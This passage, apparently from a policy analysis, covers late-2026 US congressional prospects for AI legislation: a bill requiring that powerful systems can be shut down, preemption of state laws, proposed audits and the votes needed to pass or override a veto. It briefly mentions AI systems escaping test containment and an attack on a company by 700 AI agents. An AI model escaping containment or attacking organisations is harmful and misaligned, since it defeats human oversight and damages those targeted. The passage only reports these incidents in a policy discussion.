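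The bill's prospects should improve in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats then elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members. Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and an off switch is easy to support before anyone mentions its drawbacks, but few proposals in American politics get that much support.

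Congress hasn't settled whether a federal law should replace state laws such as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including incident reporting. Trahan now wants to replace only weaker state laws, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes. She also wants companies to disclose research in which AI helps build new AI, and to submit to audits of it. This is the kind of work that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. His bill would be a natural place to address test environments that fail to contain the AI systems being tested.

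Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but incoming leaders of existing committees have lobbied against it because they would lose some of their authority. Congress was slow to act even when company leaders were asking for regulation. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, explained in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Many people would have considered the attack on a company by 700 AI agents such a moment.

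Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a kill switch law would need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. Before the elections, Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat voted to override, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
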